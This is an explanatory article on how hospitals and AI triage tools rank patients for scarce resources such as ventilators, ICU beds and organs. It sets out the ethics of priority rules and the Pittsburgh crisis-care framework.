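# Priority rules for AI systems in operating rooms, intensive care and emergency triage

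## When does an AI system have to choose between patients?

Triage means deciding which patients to treat first or, when resources run short, which to treat at all. Nurses and doctors do it every day in emergency departments, and they use much harsher criteria in disasters. Hospitals now give parts of this work to artificial intelligence (AI). Software trained on past patients' records estimates how sick a new patient is, suggests a place in the queue, or adjusts a treatment on its own.

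Most of that work concerns one patient at a time and takes nothing from anyone else. The software helps choose between patients only when there is too little of a resource, such as beds, machines, organs or a nurse's attention, to help everyone in time, and the software's output changes who gets it.

### Where one patient's care costs another

The emergency queue is the most familiar case. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94 percent of emergency departments in the United States use the index, which ranks patients from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. The triage nurse asks whether the patient needs a life-saving intervention now, and then whether the case is high-risk. For patients who seem stable, the nurse estimates how many resources they will need and checks their vital signs for danger that is not yet obvious. The Association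 concedes that some level 2 patients will have to wait for a bed, although they should not.

Long emergency waits can kill patients. In *How many deaths will it take before we see a meaningful plan* (2026), the Royal College of Emergency Medicine estimates that they were associated with 15,860 excess deaths in England in 2025. The College calculated this figure by assuming one extra death for every 72 patients who wait eight to twelve hours before admission, and applying that ratio to the 1.14 million people who waited twelve hours or more for a ward bed. It blames the shortage of ward beds. Better sorting of patients would not fix that shortage, but sorting does affect who has to wait.

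An intensive care unit may be down to its last bed or its last ventilator, a machine that moves air in and out of the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. Wunsch, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*, studied 40,439 US intensive care admissions of patients on ventilators and found that the median time on the machine was about 47 hours. A patient who gets the last ventilator will therefore probably still need it when another patient arrives the next day, and clinicians may then have to consider taking it away from the first patient. Hospitals and states adopt rules called crisis standards of care for periods when there are too few beds, staff or machines for normal treatment. Many US states had published no guidance on ventilators when COVID-19 arrived. Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020),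 in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, found guidance for only 26 of them.

Donor organs are always scarce. A donor heart can go to only one person and keeps for only a few hours outside the body. Everyone else on the list continues to wait, and some die waiting. Transplant services therefore need to rank patients on ordinary days as well as in emergencies.

A hospital can have enough equipment and still be short of skilled staff. Many hospitals keep a rapid response team, a small group of intensive care doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists whom ward staff call when a patient is deteriorating (getting worse in a way that raises the risk of death). *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, a study of nurses who call these teams, links late calls to longer hospital stays and higher mortality. In a Portuguese study described in the review *Emergency critical care*, the team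 spent a median of 35 minutes with each patient, and a second call during that time has to wait or go to somebody else. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of a rapid response system* records 95 calls over seven months at a Nigerian teaching hospital. Nobody from the team came to 11 of them, and the missing clinicians said that other clinical work had kept them away. When an AI monitor that watches every ward bed raises an alarm, it draws the team toward one patient and away from the rest.

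A device that adjusts a patient's oxygen has to balance two risks to the same patient, because too little oxygen harms organs and too much may harm them as well. People decide how to balance those risks when they set the target oxygen level. In *Automated control of inspired oxygen*, a trial with injured and surgical patients on ventilators, the researchers set a target blood oxygen saturation of 94 percent, plus or minus 2 percentage points, and the machine adjusted the oxygen to meet it.

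### Prediction, priority rule and authority

Any decision about who comes first has three parts, which people often confuse. A prediction is a factual claim about a patient, such as how likely they are to die with or without treatment. A priority rule specifies which facts count, and how much, in setting the order of treatment. Authority is the power to apply the rule or to override it by rejecting or changing what the AI system recommends or does.

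The distinction predates computers. Dominique-Jean Larrey, a French army surgeon of the 1790s, treated the most dangerously wounded first regardless of rank, and extended the practice to enemy soldiers. Basu (2026) points out in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* that armies had always sorted their wounded, and that Larrey's innovation was to disregard rank. Larrey's colleagues could have agreed with him about how serious every wound was and still have treated a colonel before a private.

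Modern software makes it easier to distinguish the predictions, the priority rule and the authority to decide, because someone has had to write each of them down. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, an economic evaluation from June 2026, describes a tool for US emergency departments that uses information such as age, sex, vital signs and the patient's main complaint. It predicts three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that the patient will need emergency surgery, and that the patient will be admitted. The priority rule lies in the thresholds that convert these probabilities into a recommended level from 1 to 5. A high enough risk of critical illness or emergency surgery leads to level 1 or 2, and the probability of admission sorts everyone else among levels 3 to 5. Data can inform the choice of thresholds but cannot settle how much risk should put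 one person ahead of another. The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a short explanation, and the nurse has the authority to assign a different level.

Two hospitals with identical information about their patients can still rank them differently. In *Winning the Lottery*, Sohmer, Fridman and colleagues (2025) applied six American allocation protocols from March 2020 to nine invented adults who all needed a ventilator when only three were available. All six protocols used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores each of six organ systems (lungs, circulation, kidneys, brain, liver and blood clotting) from 0 to 4. Totals run from 0 to 24, and a higher total means worse organ failure. Here is how five of the nine patients fared under the New York and California protocols.

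| Patient | SOFA score | New York protocol | California protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 57, late-stage multiple sclerosis | 2 | Ventilator | None |
| Man, 92, dementia | 4 | Ventilator | None |
| Woman, 28, firefighter | 5 | Ventilator | Ventilator |
| Woman, 27, 30 weeks pregnant | 10 | None | Ventilator |
| Woman, 45, nurse | 14 | None | Ventilator |

Only the firefighter received a ventilator under both the California and New York protocols. The California protocol exempted health workers and first responders from scoring, and it favoured younger and pregnant patients. The New York protocol excluded people with certain conditions and used the SOFA score for the rest. The nurse had the worst score of all nine patients, and she received a ventilator in California solely because of her job. Sohmer and colleagues conclude that no two protocols gave the same result. This slightly overstates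 their findings, because the Pittsburgh and Florida hospital protocols selected the same three recipients. The study also used only nine invented patients, so it cannot show how often protocols would disagree in practice.

Wunsch and colleagues applied the New York guideline and another prominent one, by White and Lo, to the admissions of real patients in their study. Both guidelines consider a patient's SOFA score and other illnesses. About 4,700 admissions fell into the lowest priority group under at least one guideline, but only 655 of those, or roughly one in seven, did so under both.

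The SOFA score's designers meant it to describe organ failure, not to predict outcomes, as Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) explain in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, a guide to the newly updated version. Higher scores do go with higher mortality, and ventilator protocols use the score as a stand-in for the chance of dying. Even with a better predictor, New York and California would still disagree about the nurse, because whether her job should count is an ethical question.

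Triage records become less accurate when nurses mix up how sick a patient is with how many beds are free. The Emergency Nurses Association reports that triage nurses in crowded departments have tended to assign levels according to free beds instead of illness. A level 2 patient is then recorded as level 3, which hides the shortage. The Association removed two questions from the 2023 version of the scale partly to discourage this. Software trained on such records would learn to assign levels that reflect crowding as well as illness.

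### Judging a prediction

A triage error can rank a patient as less urgent than their condition warrants (under-triage) or more urgent (over-triage). Under-triage is the obvious danger, but in a queue over-triage also harms whoever has to wait longer because of it.

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test or scale identifies. Basu cites an audit of more than five million visits to 21 emergency departments. The Emergency Severity Index had a sensitivity of about two-thirds for identifying, on arrival, patients who turned out to need a life-saving intervention as the sickest. Sensitivity means little without the number of false alarms, because a scale can achieve high sensitivity by rating everyone urgent.

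Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. If a model predicts a 30 percent risk of death for each of a hundred patients, about thirty of them should die. In the ventilator data of Wunsch and colleagues, a standard severity formula put the average risk of death at 27.9 percent, and 23.5 percent of patients died in hospital. The formula seems to have slightly overestimated the risk, although the two figures cover slightly different groups because the death rate includes only each patient's first stay on a ventilator.

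Poor calibration matters more for some priority rules than for others. If a model doubled everyone's estimated risk, a rule that takes the sickest first would still put patients in the right order, but far too many people would cross a fixed risk threshold. Ashour and El-Banna's (2026) review, *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, found that studies of AI triage often report calibration poorly, so a hospital may not know whether its rule is affected.

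### What the software is allowed to do

AI can have four roles in these decisions, and they differ in how much a human still does.

The most common use of AI is scoring, in which the software produces a number, such as an inpatient's risk of getting worse, and people decide what to do about it. About seven in ten US hospitals reported in 2024 that they used predictive AI within their electronic records, most often to forecast how inpatients would fare.

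An AI system's recommendation already contains a priority rule, as when a triage tool recommends one of five levels for a patient. Hospitals use a lot of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care, but AI that recommends a triage level is not yet routine.

When an AI system only makes recommendations, a human formally decides, but how much the human decides in practice depends on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestions without enough checking or to miss what it did not flag. If a nurse with a full waiting room accepts every suggested triage level, the system's thresholds determine how patients are ranked, even though the nurse has the authority to override them.

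An AI system decides when its output takes effect without a clinician's approval. This is uncommon inside emergency departments, where AI tools generally support clinicians and do not make medical decisions by themselves, according to Harden's *AI in Emergency Medicine* (August 2026). Software is more likely to decide before a patient reaches the emergency department. Basu describes patient portals, nurse lines and chatbots where the software's first estimate can determine whether a person reaches a clinician quickly, gets advice on self-care, or waits while their request sits unread in an inbox. This is a choice between patients, even if nobody states it, because the people the software sends through first use up clinicians' limited time.

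The fourth role is controlling a machine. In closed-loop control, a device measures the patient and adjusts the treatment itself, without a human having to act each time. For example, the O2matic PRO100 reads blood oxygen from a fingertip sensor and changes the oxygen flow. In a trial with 300 adults at four US hospitals, patients on the device spent 85 percent of the time in their target oxygen range, against 63 percent for patients whose oxygen the staff adjusted by hand (Kelley 2026, *CU Anschutz-Led Trial Finds AI System Improves Oxygen Delivery in Hospital Patients*). Hospitals in several countries already use the device, but it is still investigational in the United States, according to the medical news service epocrates. The service adds that nobody has yet shown that keeping oxygen in range changes how patients fare.

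## Which principles could decide who is treated first?

Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and four patients who need it. Doctors have estimated each patient's chance of survival with and without the ventilator, and how many years each would probably live if saved. Patient D arrived first.

| Patient | Chance with ventilator | Chance without | Gain | Years expected if saved | Life-years gained |
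|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 50 | 25 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 20 | 11 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 10 | 4.8 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 8 | 2.8 |

The gain is a patient's chance of surviving with a ventilator minus the chance of surviving without one. Multiplying the gain by the years the patient would probably live if saved gives the life-years that the ventilator adds on average.

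A rule that saves the most lives picks B, who has the largest gain, while a rule that saves the most life-years picks A. Treating the worst-off first means treating C, who will almost certainly die without the machine. First come, first served picks D, and a lottery gives each patient a one-in-four chance. All these rules use the same predictions.

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, assess eight such principles. They call a principle insufficient if it leaves out a relevant consideration, and flawed if it includes an irrelevant one. They would combine insufficient principles with others and drop flawed ones. In their view, no principle is sufficient alone, and two familiar ones, "sickest first" and "first come, first served", are flawed.

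### Saving the most lives

Saving the most lives has wide support as a rule for emergencies, partly because nobody has to judge whose life is worth more. Savulescu, Vergano and colleagues (2020) make it the first step of their triage algorithm in *An ethical algorithm for rationing life sustaining treatment during the COVID-19 pandemic*. They imagine a coastguard crew who can reach only one of two life rafts before a storm, one with five people aboard and the other with one. In an earlier survey, 88 of 90 members of the public chose to save the five. Savulescu and colleagues add that people who did not know which raft they would be on would choose the same rule, because it gives each of them the best chance of being rescued.

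One ventilator can treat only one patient at a time whatever the rule, but over many such choices a hospital would save more lives by choosing patients like B over patients like A. Time on the machine matters too, since a patient who needs it for two weeks takes the place of two who need it for one week each. Savulescu and colleagues therefore divide a patient's chance of survival by the expected length of stay, measured as a multiple of the average stay. A patient with a 50 percent chance who needs ten days, when the average is five, scores 25 percent. If B, with an 85 percent chance, needed twice the average time, B would score 42.5 percent and rank below A, who would score 60 percent with an average stay.

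Their formula uses the chance of survival with treatment and ignores the chance without it. If B's chance with the ventilator were 0.79 instead of 0.85, B's gain would fall to 0.49, and saving the most lives would mean choosing A, whose gain is 0.50. A ranking by survival on the ventilator would put B first, although B has a 0.30 chance of surviving without it.

Savulescu and colleagues accept that any such estimate has a wide margin of error, so an error of six percentage points could easily decide between A and B. The life-years ranking is less sensitive to such errors in this case, because A's chance with the ventilator would have to fall from 0.60 to below 0.32 before B ranked higher. However, that ranking also depends on a forecast of how long each patient will live.

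In *Should the Numbers Count?*, the philosopher John Taurek (1977) argued that the number of people who could be saved should not decide who is saved. He imagined a drug that could save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five strangers who each need a fifth. Most people would save the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek asked whom they are worse for. David would lose as much by dying as any of the five would, and nobody would suffer the combined loss of five deaths. Taurek accepted adding up the value of objects when deciding what to save from a burning house, but argued that a person's death matters because of what that person loses. He would flip a coin to give each of the six people an equal chance, and would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

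Taurek also argued that since David would do nothing wrong by taking the drug if he owned it, anyone else who had the drug could give it to him. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that people may give special weight to their own lives, but that this does not permit everyone else to give those lives special weight. Even if a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, a rescuer with nothing to lose should save one stranger's life rather than another stranger's arm.

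Parfit defended adding up losses by pointing out that fifty headaches involve more suffering than one, whether one person has them all or fifty people have one each. He thought equal concern was itself a reason to count the people who could be saved, because if each person counts for one, more people count for more. Parfit granted that a coin toss would give David a chance he otherwise lacks, but thought the five lives outweighed that chance.

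Readers who share Taurek's doubts may feel that Parfit assumed what he needed to prove. *Save the Five* starts from a more modest premise, that we should raise a person's chance of survival when doing so affects nobody else. Six people are in danger, and a die roll has sent one of them to a small island and five to a large one. The rescuers do not know who is where. For each person separately, they can choose to save that person only if he or she is on the small island, a one in six chance, or only if he or she is on the large one, a five in six chance. The second option is better for that person and changes nothing for the others. Choosing it for all six amounts to sending a rescue ship to the large island.

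The argument is weaker once the rescuers know who is on the small island, because that person then has no chance of rescue. *Save the Five* replies that a person's name or place in an alphabetical list seems too trivial to cancel a duty to save the five. Taurek's view might still hold where rescuers know everyone in detail and have no special concern for any of them. Doctors at the bedside may be in that position, but people who write a triage rule in advance are not.

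Taurek conceded that a coastguard captain may have a duty to save the larger group, because the ship belongs to all the islanders and they could have agreed to that policy before knowing where they would be. A public hospital's ventilators are a lot like that ship. But Taurek added that islanders who live permanently in the thinly populated south would know in advance that the policy worked against them. People with a long-term illness that lowers their odds on a ventilator are in much the same position before any emergency begins.

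A middle view is that the number of people saved matters but should not always decide who is treated first. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* suggests that in a choice between groups of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 people, giving everyone a chance may be worth more than saving one extra life. Many people seem to think similarly about small differences in the odds of survival. *Which factors should be included in triage?*, a survey of the British public, asked about moving a ventilator between patients with 49 and 51 percent chances of survival. A coin toss appealed to 37 percent of respondents, and 34 percent preferred the patient with the better odds.

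### Life-years and age

If saving a life is good because the person goes on living, saving more years seems better than saving fewer. In *Who Should Receive Life Support During a Public Health Emergency?*, White, Katz and colleagues (2009) would give priority to a healthy 60-year-old woman over another 60-year-old woman who has the same chance of surviving the emergency but has severe illnesses that will shorten her life.

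The main objection to counting life-years is that the total doesn't reflect who receives them. Persad and colleagues consider a choice between saving one 20-year-old, who might live another 60 years, and saving three 70-year-olds with ten years left each. Maximising life-years would mean saving the 20-year-old, for 60 years rather than 30, and letting the other three die. Persad and colleagues find it unclear which choice is right.

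Youngest first often leads to the same choice as life-years, but it gives priority to people who have lived the fewest years, however many they have left. The table doesn't list ages. A is probably the youngest, but C could be a 30-year-old with a serious disease and B a healthy 65-year-old. Youngest first would then rank C above B, and life-years would do the opposite.

Critics say that giving younger patients priority discriminates against older people. Persad and colleagues reply that age differs from sex or race because everyone who is 65 now was once 25. They also argue that a prudent person would reserve life-saving treatment for their younger self, to improve their odds of reaching old age. This second argument is less convincing when a hospital adopts the rule in a sudden emergency, because today's 80-year-olds were not protected by it when they were young. They have still lived longer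 than younger patients, so the first argument holds if fairness means sharing out years of life. Someone who thinks that everyone who wants to go on living has an equal claim to treatment will not accept it.

Savulescu and colleagues take a less clear position on age. They say that using age as anything other than a predictor of survival would be ageist and arguably unlawful in Britain. Yet they list priority for the young as one option for choosing between patients with similar odds, on the grounds that people who have had less life deserve more of it.

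A strict youngest-first rule would send most resources to infants. Persad and colleagues find this wrong and propose a "complete lives" system, which gives the best chances to people aged roughly 15 to 40. They argue that adolescents have formed plans and have received years of care and education that an early death would waste. But the case for youngest first was that people who have had less life should have priority, which would still put a two-month-old ahead of any adolescent. To avoid favoring the privileged, they would count the investment that people should have received by a given age, so poor adolescents would rank equally with rich ones.

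The public seems comfortable with using both chance of survival and age to decide who is treated first. In *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, Keßler and Krumpal (2025) asked 1,998 people in North America and Europe to choose between pairs of invented patients who needed the same ventilator. A patient with an 80 percent chance of survival was about 30 percentage points more likely to get it than one with a 20 percent chance. A 75-year-old was about 28 points less likely to get it than a 25-year-old. The researchers described the "youngest first" principle to respondents as treating people with the most years left, so the results cannot show whether respondents cared about years already lived or years to come.

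### Disability

Some rules count a year of life with a disability as less than a full year. Quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which health services use to compare treatments, multiply each year by a score for quality of life. Persad and colleagues cite a British scale that rated moderately impaired mobility at 0.85, so ten years with it count as 8.5 years in perfect health. If two patients are otherwise identical, the one with impaired mobility always gets lower priority. Persad and colleagues object that someone who has adapted to a wheelchair may value another year as much as anyone else does. A hospital can avoid this problem by counting lives or life-years without scoring their quality.

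That does not help people whose disability lowers their chance of survival, shortens their life or lengthens their time on a ventilator. Savulescu and colleagues accept using a characteristic to estimate a patient's outlook, but distinguish this from using it to disadvantage a group systematically. The distinction answers the charge that the rule treats disability itself as a reason to refuse care. Some groups of disabled people will still get fewer ventilators, and so lose out like the southern islanders in Taurek's example. A hospital can reduce this effect by considering only the chance of surviving the present illness, because a disability that shortens life may barely affect whether someone survives pneumonia.

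White and colleagues criticise guidelines that exclude whole groups, such as people with severe heart failure or those who depend on others because of neurological impairment. Such guidelines use long-term outlook or daily functioning as criteria for some patients but not others, and suggest that certain people are not worth saving. White and colleagues would keep everyone eligible who would normally receive a ventilator, and give ventilators to patients in order of priority until none are left.

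In Keßler and Krumpal's experiment, a patient's disability made a difference of only 1 percentage point, which was not statistically significant. But the researchers assigned disability and survival odds independently, and in real patients the two are often linked. Respondents who ignore disability but favour patients with better survival odds would therefore still turn some disabled people away.

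### Sickest first, first come and lotteries

Sickest first works well when everybody will be treated soon. A patient with a sprained ankle can wait with little harm while doctors treat a heart attack. Persad and colleagues argue that the principle works badly when the shortage lasts. If a liver always goes to the person who is sickest today, a healthier patient whose liver disease is progressing may be just as sick next year, when no liver is available. The rule also ignores how much treatment helps. C would still come first if the ventilator raised C's chance of survival from 0.02 to only 0.10.

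First come, first served is simple, and it means doctors don't have to take a machine away from someone already using it. The American Thoracic Society has defended it as a natural lottery. Persad and colleagues reply that the lottery is unfair, because well-off people hear about treatments sooner, travel faster and can queue without worrying about work or childcare. Savulescu and colleagues use it when there is enough for everyone, but object that in a shortage it makes survival depend on when a person happens to fall ill. Giving the ventilator to B leads to an average of 1.02 survivors among the four patients, compared with 0.82 if it goes to D.

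A real lottery gives everyone the same chance, needs almost no information and is hard to corrupt. In this example, it would produce 0.94 survivors on average, more than first come, first served, because D benefits least from the machine. But it ignores all other considerations. Persad and colleagues think it inappropriate to choose at random between someone who would gain 40 years and someone who would gain four months.

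Respondents in Keßler and Krumpal's study rated a lottery the least fair of eight procedures, at 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 6. First come, first served scored 3.3. But when random choice was an option in five of the cases, about 62 percent of respondents chose it at least once. People may dislike a lottery as a general rule and still want one when the choice between patients is close.

### Value to others

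Persad and colleagues describe two principles that consider a patient's role in helping others: instrumental value favors patients who could save other people if they recovered, and reciprocity favors those who fell ill because they had taken risks for others. A nurse who caught a disease at work might have a claim on both grounds.

White and colleagues doubt that instrumental value should decide who gets a ventilator in an influenza pandemic. The pandemic would probably be short and recovery slow, so a nurse put on a ventilator might not return to work in time to help. The argument for favoring health workers is more convincing for vaccines, which keep them on the job. In the example, if D were a doctor, treating D instead of B would save as many lives overall only if D later saved an average of about 0.6 other people who would otherwise have died.

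Reciprocity does not depend on D going back to work, but somebody has to decide which sacrifices count. Persad and colleagues would include past organ donors, who made a serious sacrifice, but are more doubtful about laboratory staff who make vaccines at little risk to themselves.

Both reasons can become judgments of social worth. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle considered social worth and dependants when choosing patients for scarce kidney dialysis machines. They favoured parents and churchgoers, and critics said the region was no place for a Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure. The ethics code of the American Medical Association (AMA) rules out social worth as a criterion. The public is less strict. In Keßler and Krumpal's study, having children raised a patient's chance of getting the ventilator by about 9 percentage points.

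### Combining the principles

Most proposals use several principles because each one leaves something out. A proposal can combine its principles in a weighted score, apply them in a strict order, or reserve a share of the resource for each.

White and colleagues propose a score that rates each patient on three four-point scales, for chance of survival, other illnesses that limit how long the patient will benefit, and stage of life. The patient with the lowest total gets priority. The total doesn't show how much of one factor makes up for another, such as how many years younger a patient must be to offset a worse chance of survival. It can also count age twice, because age affects both the chance of survival and the score for stage of life.

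Even published weights may not determine who is treated first, because the hospital must also choose how to put the measures on a common scale. Suppose it gives lives 80 percent of the weight and life-years 20 percent. If it divides each patient's figure by the highest in the group, patient A scores 0.93 and patient B scores 0.89. If it instead sets the lowest figure at 0 and the highest at 1, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.87, so B is treated first.

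The second method can also change the order of two patients when another leaves the queue. With equal weights, it puts A first while all four patients are waiting, but if D leaves, B moves ahead of A, even though nothing about A or B has changed. People who review such a formula in a hospital's software need to see both the weights and how the formula scales the numbers.

Ranking the principles in a strict order avoids the need to weight them, because the second is used only to break ties in the first. Exact ties are rare when software predicts risk to several decimal places, so the second principle hardly ever applies unless the hospital treats small differences as ties. The American Medical Association, for example, tells doctors to use an objective and transparent mechanism when patients do not differ substantially, but does not say how large a difference must be to count as substantial.

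The size of that margin can decide who is treated first. Suppose the rule is to save the most lives and use life-years to break ties. With a margin of four percentage points, B is treated first because that is expected to save more lives, but with a margin of six, A and B are tied and A is treated first on life-years.

Comparing patients in pairs can even produce a circle, in which no patient comes first. If the six-point margin is kept but ties go to the worse-off patient, C ranks above A, A above B, and B above C.

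Fixed bands prevent such circles, but a small difference in a patient's estimated chance of survival can then greatly change their chance of treatment. Savulescu and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, treating patients with more than about an 80 percent chance of survival and usually giving those below 10 percent other care. For the patients in between, each society could choose a lottery, a second assessment of length or quality of life, priority for health workers or the young, or a trial of treatment for a fixed time. If all four patients need the ventilator for an average time, B gets it outright with an 85 percent chance of survival. At 79 percent, B falls into the middle band with the other three, and a lottery would give B a one in four chance of getting the ventilator.

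Persad and colleagues balance the principles in their complete lives system against each other rather than applying them in a strict order. They call the system a framework, not an algorithm, and do not say how much weight each principle gets. That leaves doctors room for judgment, but it also means they cannot use the system alone to choose between A, who would gain more years, and B, who has the larger gain in survival. Anyone who built it into software would have to supply the weights.

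A hospital can also reserve a share of its supply for each principle. With ten ventilators, it might allocate eight to save the most lives and keep two for a lottery or for health workers. Everyone can then see how much each principle gets, and nobody has to decide how many life-years equal one life. The size of each share is still a moral choice, and the method doesn't work when there is only one ventilator.

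The order in which the hospital fills the shares can also change who is saved, even if the announced shares stay the same. Suppose it has two ventilators, one open to everyone and one reserved for health workers, and gives each to the eligible patient with the largest gain. B and C are health workers. If the hospital allocates the open ventilator first, B gets it and C gets the reserved one. If it allocates the reserved ventilator first, B gets it and A gets the open one.

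### Taking a ventilator from one patient for another

Suppose D is already on the ventilator when B arrives. *Palliative care in the intensive care unit* notes that in ordinary end-of-life care, most ethicists see no moral difference between stopping a treatment and never starting it. In those cases, the treatment no longer helps enough to justify its burdens or the patient does not want it, whereas D wants the ventilator and may survive because of it.

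Cameron, Savulescu and Wilkinson (2020), in *Is withdrawing treatment really more problematic than withholding treatment?*, argue that withdrawing treatment is no more problematic than withholding it. They describe John, who is 75 and has spent two weeks on a ventilator, and Donald, a 73-year-old who has just arrived. Each has less than a 10 percent chance of survival. Doctors turn Donald away to save ventilators for later patients but leave John on his, only because John came first. Arthur, a healthy 55-year-old, then arrives when every ventilator is in use. He has a better than even chance of survival and needs about a week of treatment. Cameron and colleagues would allow doctors to take John's ventilator for Arthur.

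They also argue on practical grounds that doctors who believe they can never withdraw a ventilator will refuse patients like Donald while machines stand idle. In their view, more people get a chance if the hospital uses every machine and sometimes withdraws one than if it keeps a fifth of them in reserve.

In *Withdrawal Aversion and the Equivalence Test*, Wilkinson, Butcherine and Savulescu (2019) suggest that doctors' reluctance to withdraw treatment may be a bias. They find it absurd that doctors who refuse to switch off a ventilator might feel justified in not reconnecting one that came loose by accident. They accept some exceptions where withdrawing treatment differs from withholding it in other relevant ways. For example, removing a pacemaker against a patient's will means operating on them, and a patient may have a claim to keep a custom-made device.

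McGee and Carter, in *Withdrawing and withholding treatment are not always morally equivalent*, point out that examples like John and Arthur combine withdrawing treatment with a second factor, the newcomer's much better odds. If both patients had the same chance, they argue, it would be wrong to move the ventilator, because withdrawing it, unlike withholding it from a newcomer, reopens a decision that doctors have already made, usually fairly. They accept that saving more lives might override this, so their argument may not justify keeping John on the ventilator when Arthur needs it.

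Cameron and colleagues disagree even when the two patients have equal claims, and say that strict equality would require a coin toss between the patient on the machine and the newcomer. That seems hard to defend as a standing policy. A patient who faced a new toss with each of four equal newcomers would have a one in sixteen chance of keeping the machine, and the hospital would waste days of treatment on patients it then took off the machine.

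*Withdrawing ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) treats withdrawing a ventilator for another patient's sake as killing, comparable to killing one person to give his organs to five others. It still allows that saving ten, twenty or fifty lives might justify it. The comparison is weak because the ventilator belongs to the hospital, not the patient. Wilkinson and colleagues add that many ethicists and most legal systems class switching off a ventilator as an omission.

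A ventilator that a patient lives with and brings to hospital is better compared to an organ. *Against Personal Ventilator Reallocation* likens taking one to seizing a vital organ, and warns that a hospital policy of doing so would frighten ventilator owners away from care.

People disagree about withdrawing treatment even when the patient has little hope. An Israeli commission split roughly equally over taking patients with slim chances off a ventilator, according to the *Israeli Position Paper*. In the British survey, somewhat fewer people chose the patient with better odds when that meant withdrawing treatment than when it meant withholding it. Keßler and Krumpal found that whether a patient was already on the ventilator made no difference to respondents' choices. Surveys cited by Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that health professionals feel the difference between withdrawing and withholding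 treatment more strongly.

Under the fixed-term trial that Savulescu and colleagues suggest, patients would at least know from the start that the hospital may withdraw the machine. Doctors would also have time to update their predictions, since D's original 0.40 may be out of date after several days of treatment. If D is recovering and now has a 0.70 chance with the ventilator and 0.05 without it, D's gain is 0.65, compared with 0.55 for B. The principle of saving the most lives would then keep D on the ventilator, assuming that both patients need it for about the same time.

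## What do hospital rules say when there are too few beds or ventilators?

White and colleagues' 2009 proposal outlined a way to score patients on survival, other illnesses and stage of life. White later developed it into a model hospital policy at the University of Pittsburgh. The revised version, *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), covers the whole process from a patient's arrival to the family's appeal.

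### The Pittsburgh framework from arrival to appeal

A hospital may use the framework only when critical care is full or about to be. It must also have expanded its own capacity as far as it can and been unable to transfer patients elsewhere in the region. From then on, all critically ill patients compete for the same beds and machines, whether or not the pandemic made them ill.

As in the 2009 proposal, anyone who would normally get intensive care stays eligible. Doctors still withhold it when they would without a shortage, for example after a massive brain bleed that surgeons cannot treat. People who arrive with a ventilator they use at home keep it. Staff stabilise new patients first, with temporary ventilation if necessary, and a triage team should finish scoring them within 90 minutes.

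The score starts with the patient's risk of dying in hospital. A risk below 25 percent counts as 1 point, 25 to 49 percent as 2, 50 to 75 percent as 3, and anything higher as 4. The team adds 4 points if clinicians expect the patient to die of an end-stage illness within a year even if they survive their current illness. It subtracts 1 point for frontline essential workers, including nurses, grocery clerks, farm workers and bus drivers. It also looks up the patient's home address in an online index and subtracts 1 point if the neighbourhood is among the most deprived. Patients with the lowest totals come first.

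Under this scoring system, an office worker from a prosperous suburb with a 20 percent risk of dying in hospital scores 1. A bus driver from a deprived neighbourhood with a 60 percent risk gets the same score, because the two deductions lower it from 3 to 1. The one-year rule has an even larger effect. A patient with terminal cancer and a 10 percent risk of dying in hospital scores 5 and ranks below someone with an 80 percent risk and no end-stage illness, who scores 4. If the only aim were to send as many people home alive as possible, the cancer patient would rank higher.

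At least twice a day, hospital leaders and triage officers decide which scores qualify for critical care, based on the free beds and the number of patients they expect. In a severe shortage, they might admit only patients who score 3 or less. Hospitals can use the exact scores or sort patients into three groups (1 to 3, 4 to 5, and 6 to 8). Grouping loses information, but nobody has tested the score extensively, and grouping keeps a single point from deciding who gets critical care. If two patients tie, the younger one gets the bed if their ages differ significantly. Otherwise the team chooses at random.

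Everyone who gets a ventilator gets it for a trial period, whose length depends on how the disease usually develops. Some disabled patients may need a longer trial. At each reassessment, patients who are improving keep the ventilator, and if others are waiting, the team withdraws it from those who have deteriorated substantially. A catastrophic event such as a massive stroke can end the trial early. The framework has no instruction for a patient who is neither better nor worse. It also does not let the team take a ventilator from one patient just because a new arrival has better odds, so patient D, who was on the ventilator when B arrived, would lose it only after a clear decline.

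A triage officer, generally an intensive care or emergency physician, makes these decisions instead of the patient's own doctors. The officer applies the framework with help from a nurse and an administrator, and may not use any principle outside it. This separation is meant to keep decisions objective and to spare doctors from rationing care among their own patients.

A family appealing an initial decision can argue only that the team miscalculated the score or misapplied a tie-break, and the team then recalculates. Appeals against withdrawing a ventilator go to a separate committee of at least three people, who decide by majority vote and must do so quickly enough not to harm the patients waiting for the machine. Nobody can appeal on the grounds that the framework itself is wrong, but an outside team periodically reviews the results for disparities by race, income and disability.

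### Why life-years gave way to equitable access

White's April 2020 version, which has the same title, aimed mainly to save lives and life-years. It used the SOFA score to estimate the chance of survival, and added 2 points for patients likely to die within five years and 4 for those likely to die within one. White argued that counting only the patients who leave hospital alive was too narrow a view of the greatest good.

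By April 2021 the University of Pittsburgh had dropped the five-year rule, objecting that ranking patients by long-term life expectancy penalises people whose disabilities shorten their lives and people whose illnesses are worse because of poverty or discrimination. Under the revised policy, a patient expected to live three years ranks equally with an otherwise similar patient expected to live thirty. A year earlier, the first patient would have scored 2 points more and ranked lower.

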